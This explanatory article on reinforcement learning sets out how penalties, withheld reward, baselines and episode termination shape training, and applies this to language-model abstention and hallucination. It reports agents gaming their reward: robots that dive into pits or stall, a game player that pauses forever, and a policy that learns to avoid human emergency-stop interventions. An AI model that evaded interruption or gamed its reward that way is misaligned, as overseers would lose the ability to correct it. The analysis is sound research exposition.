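# Punishment in reinforcement learning: how penalties differ from withheld reward

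## What reward, penalty and withheld reward mean in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. The system tries something, a rule or a judge turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This number is called the reward, even when it is zero or negative. Engineers have trained programs this way to play backgammon and Go, control robots and, more recently, solve mathematics problems in written language.

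A designer who wants less of some behaviour can penalise it or withhold reward. A penalty gives the behaviour a negative reward or subtracts an amount from its score. Withholding reward means giving it zero or a smaller positive reward when a better attempt would have earned more. A fine and a missed bonus are different events for a person, but a penalty and withheld reward are often exactly the same for a training algorithm, and it takes some arithmetic to see when.

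### The parts of a training problem

The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) uses the example of a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. The pole falls unless something keeps moving the cart underneath it. At each time step, the learning system, or agent, is in a state that describes where the cart is, how fast it is moving and how far the pole leans. The agent then takes an action, here a push to the left or right. It chooses according to its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Before training, the agent might push left with probability 0.5 however the pole leans.

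An episode is one attempt, from the starting state until the pole falls past a set angle or the cart runs off the track. Suppose each step without a failure earns a reward of +1. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, so an agent that keeps the pole up for three steps has a return of 3. Usually later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward by one more factor of γ for every step it lies in the future:

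G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 the same three steps give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Discounting matters most for tasks that never end, where an endless run of +1s would otherwise add up to infinity. The value of a state under a policy is the expected (average) return from following the policy from that state onward, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

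The textbook also describes another way to score the same task. Balancing becomes a single endless task in which the pole is set upright after each fall, and the reward is −1 for each failure and 0 for every other step. A failure K steps away contributes about −γᴷ to the return. With γ = 0.9, that is about −0.35 for a fall ten steps away and −0.005 for one fifty steps away. This version has only penalties and the other has only positive rewards, but in both the best strategy is to keep the pole up for as long as possible.

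### Four terms from psychology

Much of the vocabulary comes from experiments on animals, and it can be confusing. Take a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. If each press now also brings a shock, and the rat presses less, psychologists call that positive punishment, "positive" because the experimenter adds something unpleasant. If each press instead makes the experimenter take away food the rat already has, that is negative punishment. In extinction, a press no longer brings food or any other consequence, and the rat's pressing gradually fades.

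Negative reinforcement is the term people most often get wrong. It makes a behaviour more frequent because the behaviour removes something unpleasant, whereas punishment makes a behaviour less frequent. For example, if pressing a lever switches off a mild shock that is already running, a rat presses it more.

Sutton and Barto see no pressing need for these distinctions in their framework, since a single number that can be positive or negative covers all the cases. They do warn that a negative signal in reinforcement learning is different from negative reinforcement as the psychologist B. F. Skinner used the term. Some of the language-model literature does call a negative signal "negative reinforcement". In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the phrase to mean that a model's wrong answers receive −1 and training makes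 them less likely, which a psychologist would call punishment. "Wrong-answer-only training" is a safer name for a method that lowers the probability of incorrect attempts and does not update on correct ones.

A zero can also be hard to classify, at least for people. In *The influence of trial order on learning from reward vs. punishment* (Moustafa, Gluck and colleagues, 2015), students sorted four images into two categories. For two of the images, a right guess earned 25 points and a wrong guess brought no feedback. For the other two, a wrong guess lost 25 points and a right guess brought no feedback. The same blank screen could therefore mean a missed reward or an avoided penalty, depending on the image. The researchers then fitted a learning model to each student's choices, letting the value of the blank screen vary from −1 (as bad as losing points) to +1 (as good as winning them).

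Among the 17 students who began with reward trials only, the fitted value of a blank screen was below zero after the first 80 trials, so a missing reward worked somewhat like a punishment. In another group of 36, who met reward and punishment trials mixed together, the fitted value of a missing reward was on average above zero. Those students also switched their answer more often after losing points than after failing to win any. These results are inferred from a fitted model in small groups, and the first group's negative value was no longer distinguishable from zero once they had done all 160 trials. Still, the value of "no points" depended on which other outcomes were possible, and something similar holds for the arithmetic of training.

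### Where a penalty enters

The most direct place to put a penalty is the reward itself. Examples are the −1 for a fallen pole and a small deduction for each second a robot wastes. The training algorithm adds the penalty to everything else in the return, so enough positive reward elsewhere can offset it.

A designer can also keep harm out of the reward and measure it separately. A robot might earn reward for speed while a separate number, the cost, counts its collisions. A constraint then sets a limit on the expected cost, and extra speed cannot make up for exceeding it.

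The remaining place is the update, the step in which the algorithm changes the policy. Many algorithms give each sampled action or finished attempt a weight, and a negative weight makes that action or attempt less likely in future. The weight can be negative even when the reward is not. Sutton and Barto call the weight the reinforcement signal, the number that multiplies the change to the parameters, to distinguish it from the reward signal. The two signals are the same in some algorithms, but they differ in most of those in the textbook because the algorithm first subtracts some expectation from the reward.

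A scoring rule may contain no negative numbers even when training makes half the attempts in every batch less likely. This is easy to miss when reading that a model "was punished" for something.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Sutton and Barto put the matter to their students as an exercise: "Are the signs of these rewards important, or only the intervals between them?" For a task that never ends, the answer is only the intervals. Suppose the designer adds the same constant c to every reward. The return from any state then grows by

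c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ),

and this amount is the same for every state and for every policy. If policy A had a higher value than policy B before, it still has, by the same margin.

The exercise refers to a 25-square grid world where an agent moves one square at a time, with γ = 0.9. Bumping into the edge earns −1, ordinary moves earn 0, and any move from one of two special squares earns +10 or +5. Under a policy that moves at random, the better special square has a value of 8.8 and the worst corner has a value of −2.0. If 1 is added to every reward, a bump earns 0, an ordinary move earns 1, moves from the special squares earn 11 and 6, and no reward is negative. Every value rises by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, to 18.8 for the better special square and 8.0 for the worst corner. The bump has changed from a penalty to a withheld reward, but the best policy is the same.

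*Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) starts from a family of algorithms that subtract the average reward from each reward. In endless tasks, this removes a large offset that all the states share, and it does not change the ranking of policies because the shift affects them all equally. In tasks that can end, the constant is subtracted more times in a longer episode, so the shift can change which policy is best.

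Adding the same constant to every reward can harm learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ = 0.99, an offset of 100 on each reward adds 10,000 to every value, and a neural network estimating those values must still find differences of perhaps 1 or 2 between them. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) explains that errors in approximating the large common part can mask the useful part that differs from state to state. In its experiments, a large common offset harmed learning, and subtracting an estimate of the average reward removed the harm. A designer who makes all the rewards very negative may well get a worse agent, but the same numerical problem would arise if the rewards were all very positive.

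### The policy-gradient update

The same question comes up again, in a slightly different form, for the methods that now train language models. A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters θ directly. Its simplest version, which has the name REINFORCE, samples an action a in state s, waits to see the return G, and then makes the change

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ln π(a | s, θ).

π(a | s, θ) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, α is a small step size, and ∇ln π is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The update is proportional to the return G, so a positive G makes the action more likely, a negative G makes it less likely, and a G of zero leaves the parameters unchanged.

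Taken at face value, this makes the sign of the reward look all-important. But an algorithm may subtract a baseline b, a reference level such as the average return, and use G − b in place of G. The difference is the advantage, and now the sign of the advantage decides whether an action becomes more or less likely. Sutton and Barto show in one line that the subtraction does not change the expected update, as long as b does not depend on which action the policy took. Averaged over all the actions, the baseline contributes

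b · Σ π(a) ∇ln π(a) = b · Σ ∇π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total, and a weight common to all the actions cancels out.

Suppose a policy solves a problem one time in four, and a single parameter raises or lowers this chance along a logistic curve. The gradient term is then +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. If successes score 1 and failures score 0, the average update is 0.25 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.1875, all of it from successes. If successes score 0 and failures score −1, the average update is 0.75 × (−1) × (−0.25) = 0.1875, all of it from failures. On average, rewarding only successes therefore moves the parameter by the same amount and in the same direction as penalising only failures. Scores of +1 and −1 double the average update to 0.375.

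The two schemes agree only on average. Their updates from a single sampled attempt are quite different. With scores of 1 and 0, three attempts in four produce no update. A baseline doesn't change the expected update, but it can greatly affect how much individual updates vary, and a good one speeds up learning. Sutton and Barto recommend using a baseline for this reason.

Withholding reward can do less to remove a learned behaviour in training than the psychological term "extinction" suggests. Suppose a policy has learned to press a lever, and then every action starts to give zero reward. A rat would slowly stop pressing. In the policy-gradient calculation, the expected update is zero, with or without a baseline, because no action is now better than any other. Individual updates may still change the policy, but on average they don't move it away from the lever unless another action gives more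 reward or pressing is penalized. An agent that learns values and chooses by comparing them behaves more like the rat, because its estimate for the lever falls towards zero and its preference for pressing falls with it.

### Eight attempts, two correct

When a language model is trained on problems with checkable answers, the baseline usually comes from its own attempts. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the group's average mark serves as the baseline, a method called group centring. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) gives the formulas for the common algorithms. GRPO, one of the most popular, subtracts the group average from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.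 RLOO, a related algorithm, leaves an attempt's own reward out of the average, which keeps the baseline independent of that attempt. The difference is small. With eight attempts, including the attempt's own reward shrinks each centred reward to seven-eighths of the RLOO figure.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. With scores of 1 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. With scores of +1 and −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.866, so a correct attempt again gets 1.5/0.866 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.5/0.866 = −0.58.

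| Scores for right and wrong | Treatment | Weight on each of the 2 correct attempts | Weight on each of the 6 failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | no baseline | +1 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | no baseline | +1 | −1 |
| 1 and 0 | group average subtracted | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| +1 and −1 | group average subtracted | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | average subtracted, then divided by standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |
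| +1 and −1 | average subtracted, then divided by standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |

A failed attempt that gets a reward of 0 without a baseline produces no update. It may still become less likely, but only because correct attempts gain probability at the expense of everything else. A reward of −1 without a baseline lowers its probability directly, and so does a reward of 0 with group centring, even though the scoring contains no negative numbers. After full GRPO, nobody could tell from the weights which scoring rule the designer had chosen.

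Subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty as well as its sign. If p is the share of correct attempts, correct attempts get a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and incorrect ones get −√(p/(1 − p)), for any pair of scores in which the correct one is higher. Lowering the score for wrong answers from −1 to −100 therefore changes nothing. Without the division, the larger penalty would only make the training step longer, scaling both weights up by the same factor.

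In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) analyse such schemes by comparing the total weight on successes with the total weight on failures. In the centred rows of the table the totals match (2 × 0.75 up against 6 × 0.25 down, for instance), whereas uncentred scores of +1 and −1 put three times as much total weight on failures as on successes. They also object that what people now call an "advantage" rarely has its classical meaning and is often just a weight that decides how much an attempt counts. Their overview is inconsistent about plain REINFORCE, which it lists as putting weight on failures. That is true for scores of +1 and −1, but not for the scores of 1 and 0 that the overview assumes.

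If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the group average, which is 0 with scores of 1 and 0, and −1 with scores of +1 and −1. The centred reward is then zero for every attempt, so the model learns nothing from the group, however large the penalty. Heckel and colleagues consider this a waste and test other weightings. One divides the centred reward by the share of correct attempts, which gives +3 and −1 when two of the eight attempts are correct. They keep the −1 for wrong answers even when the group has no correct answer.

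This weighting and a similar one raised a model's success rate on arithmetic puzzles from about 2.5 per cent to about 80 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for GRPO and RLOO. In two experiments where the model started at 30 or 40 per cent, there was no notable difference. The gain is hard to attribute to the all-failed groups alone, since the same weightings also give more influence to groups with only a few successes. It does show that how right and wrong answers are weighted can matter when the scoring rule stays fixed.

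In many cases, then, a penalty and a withheld reward provide the same training signal, but this equivalence requires three conditions. The added constant must reach every policy equally often, which fails when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. Attempts must receive only two grades, because with a middle grade the designer can move one score relative to the other two, and no baseline undoes that. The harm must also be included in the same number as the reward. Even then, the argument about baselines concerns the average update, while a real training run uses a finite number of samples, each of which makes a particular answer more or less likely.

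## An agent that can end its episode early

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in an endless task, but an agent that can end its episode controls how many times it receives the constant. A penalty on every step then gives the agent a reason to stop early, and a bonus gives it a reason never to finish.

### A goal, a pit and an open field

A robot on a large field is 15 steps from a goal and one step from a pit. The step that reaches the goal gives a bonus of 10 and ends the episode. Falling into the pit also ends the episode, but with no bonus. The robot can also wander forever. Every step, including the last, gives a constant reward c, and the discount factor is 0.9.

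The bonus comes on the fifteenth step, so the discount applies 14 times and reduces it to 10 × 0.9¹⁴ = 2.29. The 15 constants add up to c × (1 − 0.9¹⁵)/(1 − 0.9) = 7.94c. Going to the goal is therefore worth 7.94c + 2.29, the pit is worth c, and wandering is worth c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c.

| Constant per step | Goal | Pit | Wandering | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5.65 | −1 | −10 | jump into the pit |
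| 0 | 2.29 | 0 | 0 | go to the goal |
| +2 | 18.17 | 2 | 20 | wander |

A designer who wants the robot to hurry might give it a penalty of 1 per step. The best policy is then to jump into the pit, because one penalty gives a higher return than fifteen penalties followed by a discounted bonus. If the designer instead gives a reward of 2 per step, perhaps to keep the robot out of the pit, the robot never finishes.

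The goal is the best choice only while c lies between about −0.33 and 1.11. The upper limit is the same at any distance, because one step from the goal the robot chooses between the bonus of 10 and later constants worth 9c. The lower limit depends on distance. With c = −1, going to a goal eight steps away is worth −0.91, slightly better than the pit at −1, but going to a goal nine steps away is worse than the pit. A step penalty that works in a small test field can therefore fail in a larger one. Until the robot has found the goal, it can compare only the pit at −1 with wandering at −10, so the size of the bonus makes no difference.

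Either raising the bonus above about 30 or adding a penalty of 5 for falling into the pit would fix the problem in this particular field. But both figures depend on the distance to the goal, which a designer often doesn't know.

### Letting the ended state keep paying

When an episode ends, the rewards stop. For calculating returns, this is the same as moving to an absorbing state, which the robot can never leave and which gives a reward of 0 at every step. This 0 is easy to overlook because nobody has to write it down. It is better than the reward for any ordinary step when c = −1, but worse when c = +2.

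Adding c to every reward on the field leaves the ended state's reward at 0. To fix this, a programmer can add c there too, so that the robot keeps receiving c at every step after the episode ends. With c = −1, a robot in the pit gets −1 for the fall and −1 for every step afterwards, a discounted total of −10, which is the same as for wandering. The goal is worth −10 + 2.29 = −7.71. With c = +2, the goal is worth 22.29, while the pit and wandering are each worth 20. The goal leads by 2.29 whatever c is. A programmer can get the same result by adding the discounted sum of the later rewards, γc/(1 − γ), to the last reward of the episode. With c = −1, that sum is −9.

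This repair would ruin some tasks. If the agent in the cart-pole problem kept earning +1 per step forever after the pole fell, every policy would have the same return and the agent would have no reason to balance the pole. A step penalty may also represent a real expense, such as electricity, that stopping early would save. The designer has to decide what value to give the end of an episode, and zero may be wrong.

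### Death in a theory of ideal agents

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out this effect for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in. No computer could run AIXI, but it is simple enough to prove things about. In this model, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin et al. interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and stops acting. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the chance of death is 0.03.

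For an agent that maximises expected return, the paper proves that this kind of death has the same value as an absorbing state with zero reward. It then considers an agent that knows its true environment and has an action that leads to certain death. If no reward is negative and some other action has a value above zero, the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses death. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, although the differences between the rewards stay the same. As in the field, the effect disappears if someone adds an explicit death state and shifts its reward along with the others.

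Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with all-negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that a safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. The timing is also a problem, because the agent would end itself as soon as it could, which might be long before it became dangerous or after it already had.

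AIXI itself has to estimate its chance of death from experience, which never includes dying, so each step it survives counts as evidence that there was no risk. If one hypothesis gives a 10 per cent chance of death at each step and another gives none, surviving 20 steps favours the second by about 8 to 1. Along the path the agent takes, its estimated chance of death approaches zero even if the true chance does not. Ordinary training avoids this problem because the algorithm can learn from an episode that has ended and then start a new one.

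### Imitation learners that loop or quit

The same bias appeared in practice in adversarial imitation learning, where a system learns from an expert's demonstrations. One network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner's reward depends on D. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Both give a higher score to actions that look more like the expert's, but the learner can gain by prolonging the episode under the first formula and by ending it early under the second.

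*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the first formula with a task that has a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes straight through, but a learner can also step back from the middle to the start. The first move earns about 0.30, the move to the goal about 0.48 and the step back roughly nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77, so a learner that steps back once before going to the goal outscores the expert, with a return of 1.06. The straight route would have the higher return only if the first move earned less than about 2 per cent of the reward for reaching the goal.

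In an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the researchers fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so the reward was the same positive number at every step and contained no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions directly. Most of what it needed to learn was to stay upright for longer, and any constant positive reward would have encouraged that.

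The bias worked the other way for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the positive formula and 600 human demonstrations, the arm failed completely. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give rewards of either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and learners commonly ended the episode early instead of learning to imitate.

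Kostrikov and colleagues addressed these problems by learning the reward of the absorbing state. They added a marker to the state to show that the episode was over, and let the discriminator score ended states like any others. If the expert's demonstrations finish at the goal, an ended state resembles the expert's behavior and scores well. But if the expert keeps hopping, a learner that has fallen over doesn't resemble it and scores poorly. With this change the arm learned quickly. They also tried adding the discounted sum of all later rewards to the last reward, but training was much less stable. With a discount factor of 0.99, that sum multiplies any error in the absorbing state's reward by 99.

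### Which sign to use, and what a fall costs

More recent systems often choose the reward's sign to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a large robot-control model with a reward learned from demonstrations. If such a reward is positive, the paper warns, the robot may "stay alive" to collect more of it and never complete the task. The researchers therefore subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, making them all negative. This suits their tasks because success ends the episode, so the quickest way to stop the penalties is to succeed, but in the field with the pit it would send the robot straight into the pit.

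Designers of walking robots usually worry that the robot will end an episode early, since the easiest way to do so is to fall over. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains walking behaviour from human motion, discourages this by adding a constant positive reward at every step. The constant also keeps the total reward positive. If the total were negative, the robot would have an incentive to fall.

The reward on the last step can be a poor measure of how much a fall reduces an agent's return. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists the rewards for three simulated robots. One gets an explicit −1 when the episode ends in failure. Another gets 0, because its reward cannot go below zero and it loses its bonus for being healthy. The third, an ant-like robot, still receives its healthy bonus of 1 on the final step, minus penalties for movement and contact. But the ant loses every later bonus. With a discount factor of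 0.99, an endless series of those bonuses starting on the next step is worth 99, which is far larger than the explicit penalty of −1.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates this hidden penalty. In its setting, an expert can press an emergency stop while a policy is running, and training adjusts the policy while trying to keep it close to its original behaviour. In one experiment, interventions carried no reward of any kind, but each one ended the episode. The policy still learned to avoid interventions because losing the later rewards outweighed the other training objectives, and its success rate collapsed.

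The fix was to treat the stop as a truncation instead of a termination. A value-learning algorithm normally updates its estimate towards the current reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. At a termination it drops the second term, so all later reward counts as zero. It keeps that term at a truncation, even though the attempt has stopped. The expert can then interrupt the robot without erasing its possible later reward from the estimate.

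### Pausing, doing nothing and declaring the job done

A hobbyist's program for old Nintendo games also stalled and jumped into pits, though it did not use reinforcement learning. It identified numbers in a game's memory that went up while a person played, then searched for button presses that made them go up. At Tetris it stacked the pieces badly and completed no lines. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never unpaused, which kept it from losing. In another game, the program seems to have counted pausing as modest progress because numbers such as the position in the music kept rising. In Super Mario Bros. it sometimes jumped into pits, probably because its score did not count lives and a restart set it back only a little.

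Agents trained with penalties can stall in much the same way. *RLVP* (2026) advises against penalising an agent for unproductive steps, because the easiest way to avoid them is to take no steps at all. When the researchers trained agents with penalties and no reward for the outcome, the success rate fell to zero in every run, while runs without penalties kept making progress. They call this the "inaction trap". They recommend keeping the reward for finishing the task and pairing each penalty with some credit for doing the right thing.

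A penalty can also stop a system from quitting too soon. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to draw an image, then check and edit it over several rounds until it declares the image done. Under the main scoring rule, the model loses 0.5 points for declaring a wrong image done and gets only the image's own score for declaring a correct one done. It gains nothing extra by stopping early, and it keeps repairing its images.

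The researchers then added a bonus for correctly declaring an image done and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already correct. The confidence at which stopping breaks even dropped from 1.0 to 0.5, and final accuracy fell from 82 to 79. Of the 116 final failures, 112 were wrong images that the model had declared done. The comparison used one random seed and introduced the bonus and penalty together, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the bonus. A language model that can decline a question for a score of zero can avoid penalties in a similar way.

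Sometimes the training system ends the attempt itself. *ESPO* (2026) stops some of a language model's attempts early and treats each one as a permanent failure, with zero reward before the stop and a single penalty at the stop. It uses this instead of a penalty at every step that varies with the model's state, because the model might learn to change the internal scores used to calculate that penalty without getting better at the task.

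### Why negative rewards can encourage exploration

The zero point also matters because algorithms that learn values usually start with estimates near zero for actions they have never tried. Suppose button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives a reward of 2. Both estimates start at 0, and the agent always presses the button with the higher estimate, beginning with A. The estimate for A rises to 1 while B's stays at 0, so the agent never tries B. Now subtract 3 from both rewards. The agent presses A and gets −2, so B's estimate of 0 is now higher. It presses B, gets −1 and stays with B. B is better by 1 in both cases, but the agent discovers this only when the rewards are negative.

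*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends this to neural networks. Adding b to every reward in an endless task moves every true value by b/(1 − γ), so starting the estimates at zero has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and starting the estimates at −b/(1 − γ). With b = −1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the estimates for untried actions start 10 points higher. A positive b makes them start too low, and the agent tends to stick with actions it has already tried.

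In their experiments, a negative shift helped an agent find the far corner of a maze where only the goal gave a reward. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward also improved a standard value-learning algorithm on five exploration tasks, including MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. A curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, made the same algorithm worse. The bonus was always positive, so places the agent had already visited looked better than places it hadn't. The bonus helped when the researchers subtracted a constant to make it negative.

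The opposite shift works better for an agent that learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. Such an agent cannot try a new action and correct a mistaken estimate, so optimism about untried actions is dangerous. In these experiments, adding a constant to the rewards improved learning and subtracting one made it worse. Sun and colleagues added 8 in most cases, but 1 worked better on one dataset and 50 on another, and they have no theory for choosing the number.

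*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) studies whether sending the agent back to the start at random moments speeds up learning. In a version of MountainCar with a wider valley, the researchers gave the agent −1 per step and 0 at the goal, and ran 2,048 copies at each reset rate. The learning curves mostly overlapped, and the most frequent resets slightly hurt learning. The paper attributes this to the penalty providing a learning signal on every move, so that finding the goal is no longer the main difficulty.

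In both the valley and the maze, the goal is the only useful way out, so a negative shift can encourage exploration without making a worse ending attractive. If the maze also contained a pit, the shift would still make untried routes look promising, but it would also make the pit attractive as an easy way to stop the penalties.

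## A test that scores wrong answers below "I don't know"

A language model can also stop early by replying "I don't know" to a question. If that reply always earns zero, the scores for right and wrong answers determine whether stopping is better than trying to answer, much as the step penalty did for the robot near the pit.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should guess whenever p is above zero. Even a random date for a stranger's birthday, right about once in 365 tries, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

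Now let a wrong answer cost k points. The expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only when

p > k/(1 + k).

| Penalty k for a wrong answer | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score for an answer with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

A designer can get the same thresholds without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. Adding k to all three scores and dividing by 1 + k gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and k/(1 + k) for abstaining. With k = 3, abstaining earns 0.75, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.75. Each question gets exactly one score, so the added constant can't favour shorter or longer attempts as it did in the field.

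### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to explain why language models confidently state falsehoods, which is called hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their account begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a particular birthday has little basis for telling the true date from a false one. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" to these questions, but developers want their models to do well on standard tests, and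 most of those tests reward guessing.

In a hypothetical 100-question test, two models can each reliably answer 70 questions. On the remaining 30, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 3 right. If the test counts only right answers, the model that guesses scores 73 and the one that abstains scores 70. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the model that guesses scores 46 and the one that abstains still scores 70.

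The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks, covering subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10. Its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing made-up facts.

This survey of how tests are marked doesn't establish how much the marking affects training. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The evidence is stronger for models trained directly on a two-level score. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions, scoring right answers 1 and everything else 0, and the model soon stopped abstaining altogether.

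Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the threshold formula solved for the penalty. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

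Some school exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties and told students about them. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that often answers "I don't know" may score best under one marking scheme and a model that usually guesses may score best under another. If the instructions state the penalty, a single model can adjust to each threshold, and testers can check whether it does. The researchers want the main benchmarks to include stated penalties, because a separate test for hallucinations would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

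The proposal treats all mistakes as equally bad, and it fits a single factual question better than a request for a biography, because a biography may contain several errors, some worse than others. The same four researchers published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026.

### Two right, four wrong, two abstaining

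Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, answering correctly twice, incorrectly four times and with "I don't know" twice. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If correct answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, the weights are the same as in the earlier example with two correct attempts out of eight, so training pushes "I don't know" down exactly as hard as a wrong answer.

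If wrong answers score −1 instead, the average is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.829. Abstaining scores 0, which is above the average, so its weight is 0.25/0.829 = +0.30 and training now encourages it.

| Score for a wrong answer | Weight on each right answer | Weight on each wrong answer | Weight on each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| −1 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
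| −3 | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 |
| −9 | +1.10 | −1.00 | +0.89 |

With only two grades, the size of the penalty cancelled out. With "I don't know" as a third grade, it matters: the larger the penalty, the closer abstaining comes to being encouraged as much as a right answer. When a wrong answer scores −9, abstaining gets most of the encouragement that a right answer gets.

Training makes abstaining more likely when the group's average score is below zero, which happens when there are fewer than k right answers for every wrong one. This is the same threshold as before, applied to the attempts in the group. With k = 1, a group of four right, two wrong and two abstaining attempts gives each abstention a weight of −0.30, so training makes abstaining less likely.

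A group with no right answers again has only two grades. If six attempts are wrong and two are abstentions, each abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58 whatever the size of the penalty, so a mild penalty pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a severe one.

### Training with three scores

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Their main models were two open ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without documents to consult. Another language model marked the answers. For comparison, they trained with a two-level reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which gives the same GRPO weights as rewards of 1 and 0.

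On CRAG with documents, the original Llama got 48.8 per cent of the questions right and 43.5 per cent wrong. Two-level training raised the share of right answers to 60.3 per cent, but the model almost never abstained and got 39.5 per cent wrong. With the three-level reward, it got 56.6 per cent right and 19.4 per cent wrong, and abstained on 24.0 per cent. Compared with two-level training, the three-level reward reduced right answers by about 4 percentage points and wrong answers by about 20.

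Averaged over all four sets, again with documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 47.7 per cent with the two-level reward to 18.8 per cent with the three-level one, while its right answers fell from 52.2 to 44.4 per cent. Both fell further for Qwen. Its wrong answers went from 50.1 to 14.6 per cent and its right answers from 47.9 to 37.6 per cent, slightly below the 38.6 per cent it had before training.

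The three-level Llama seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. On a set of CRAG questions that hardly any method could answer, it abstained 84.5 per cent of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the two-level model was wrong on nearly all the questions.

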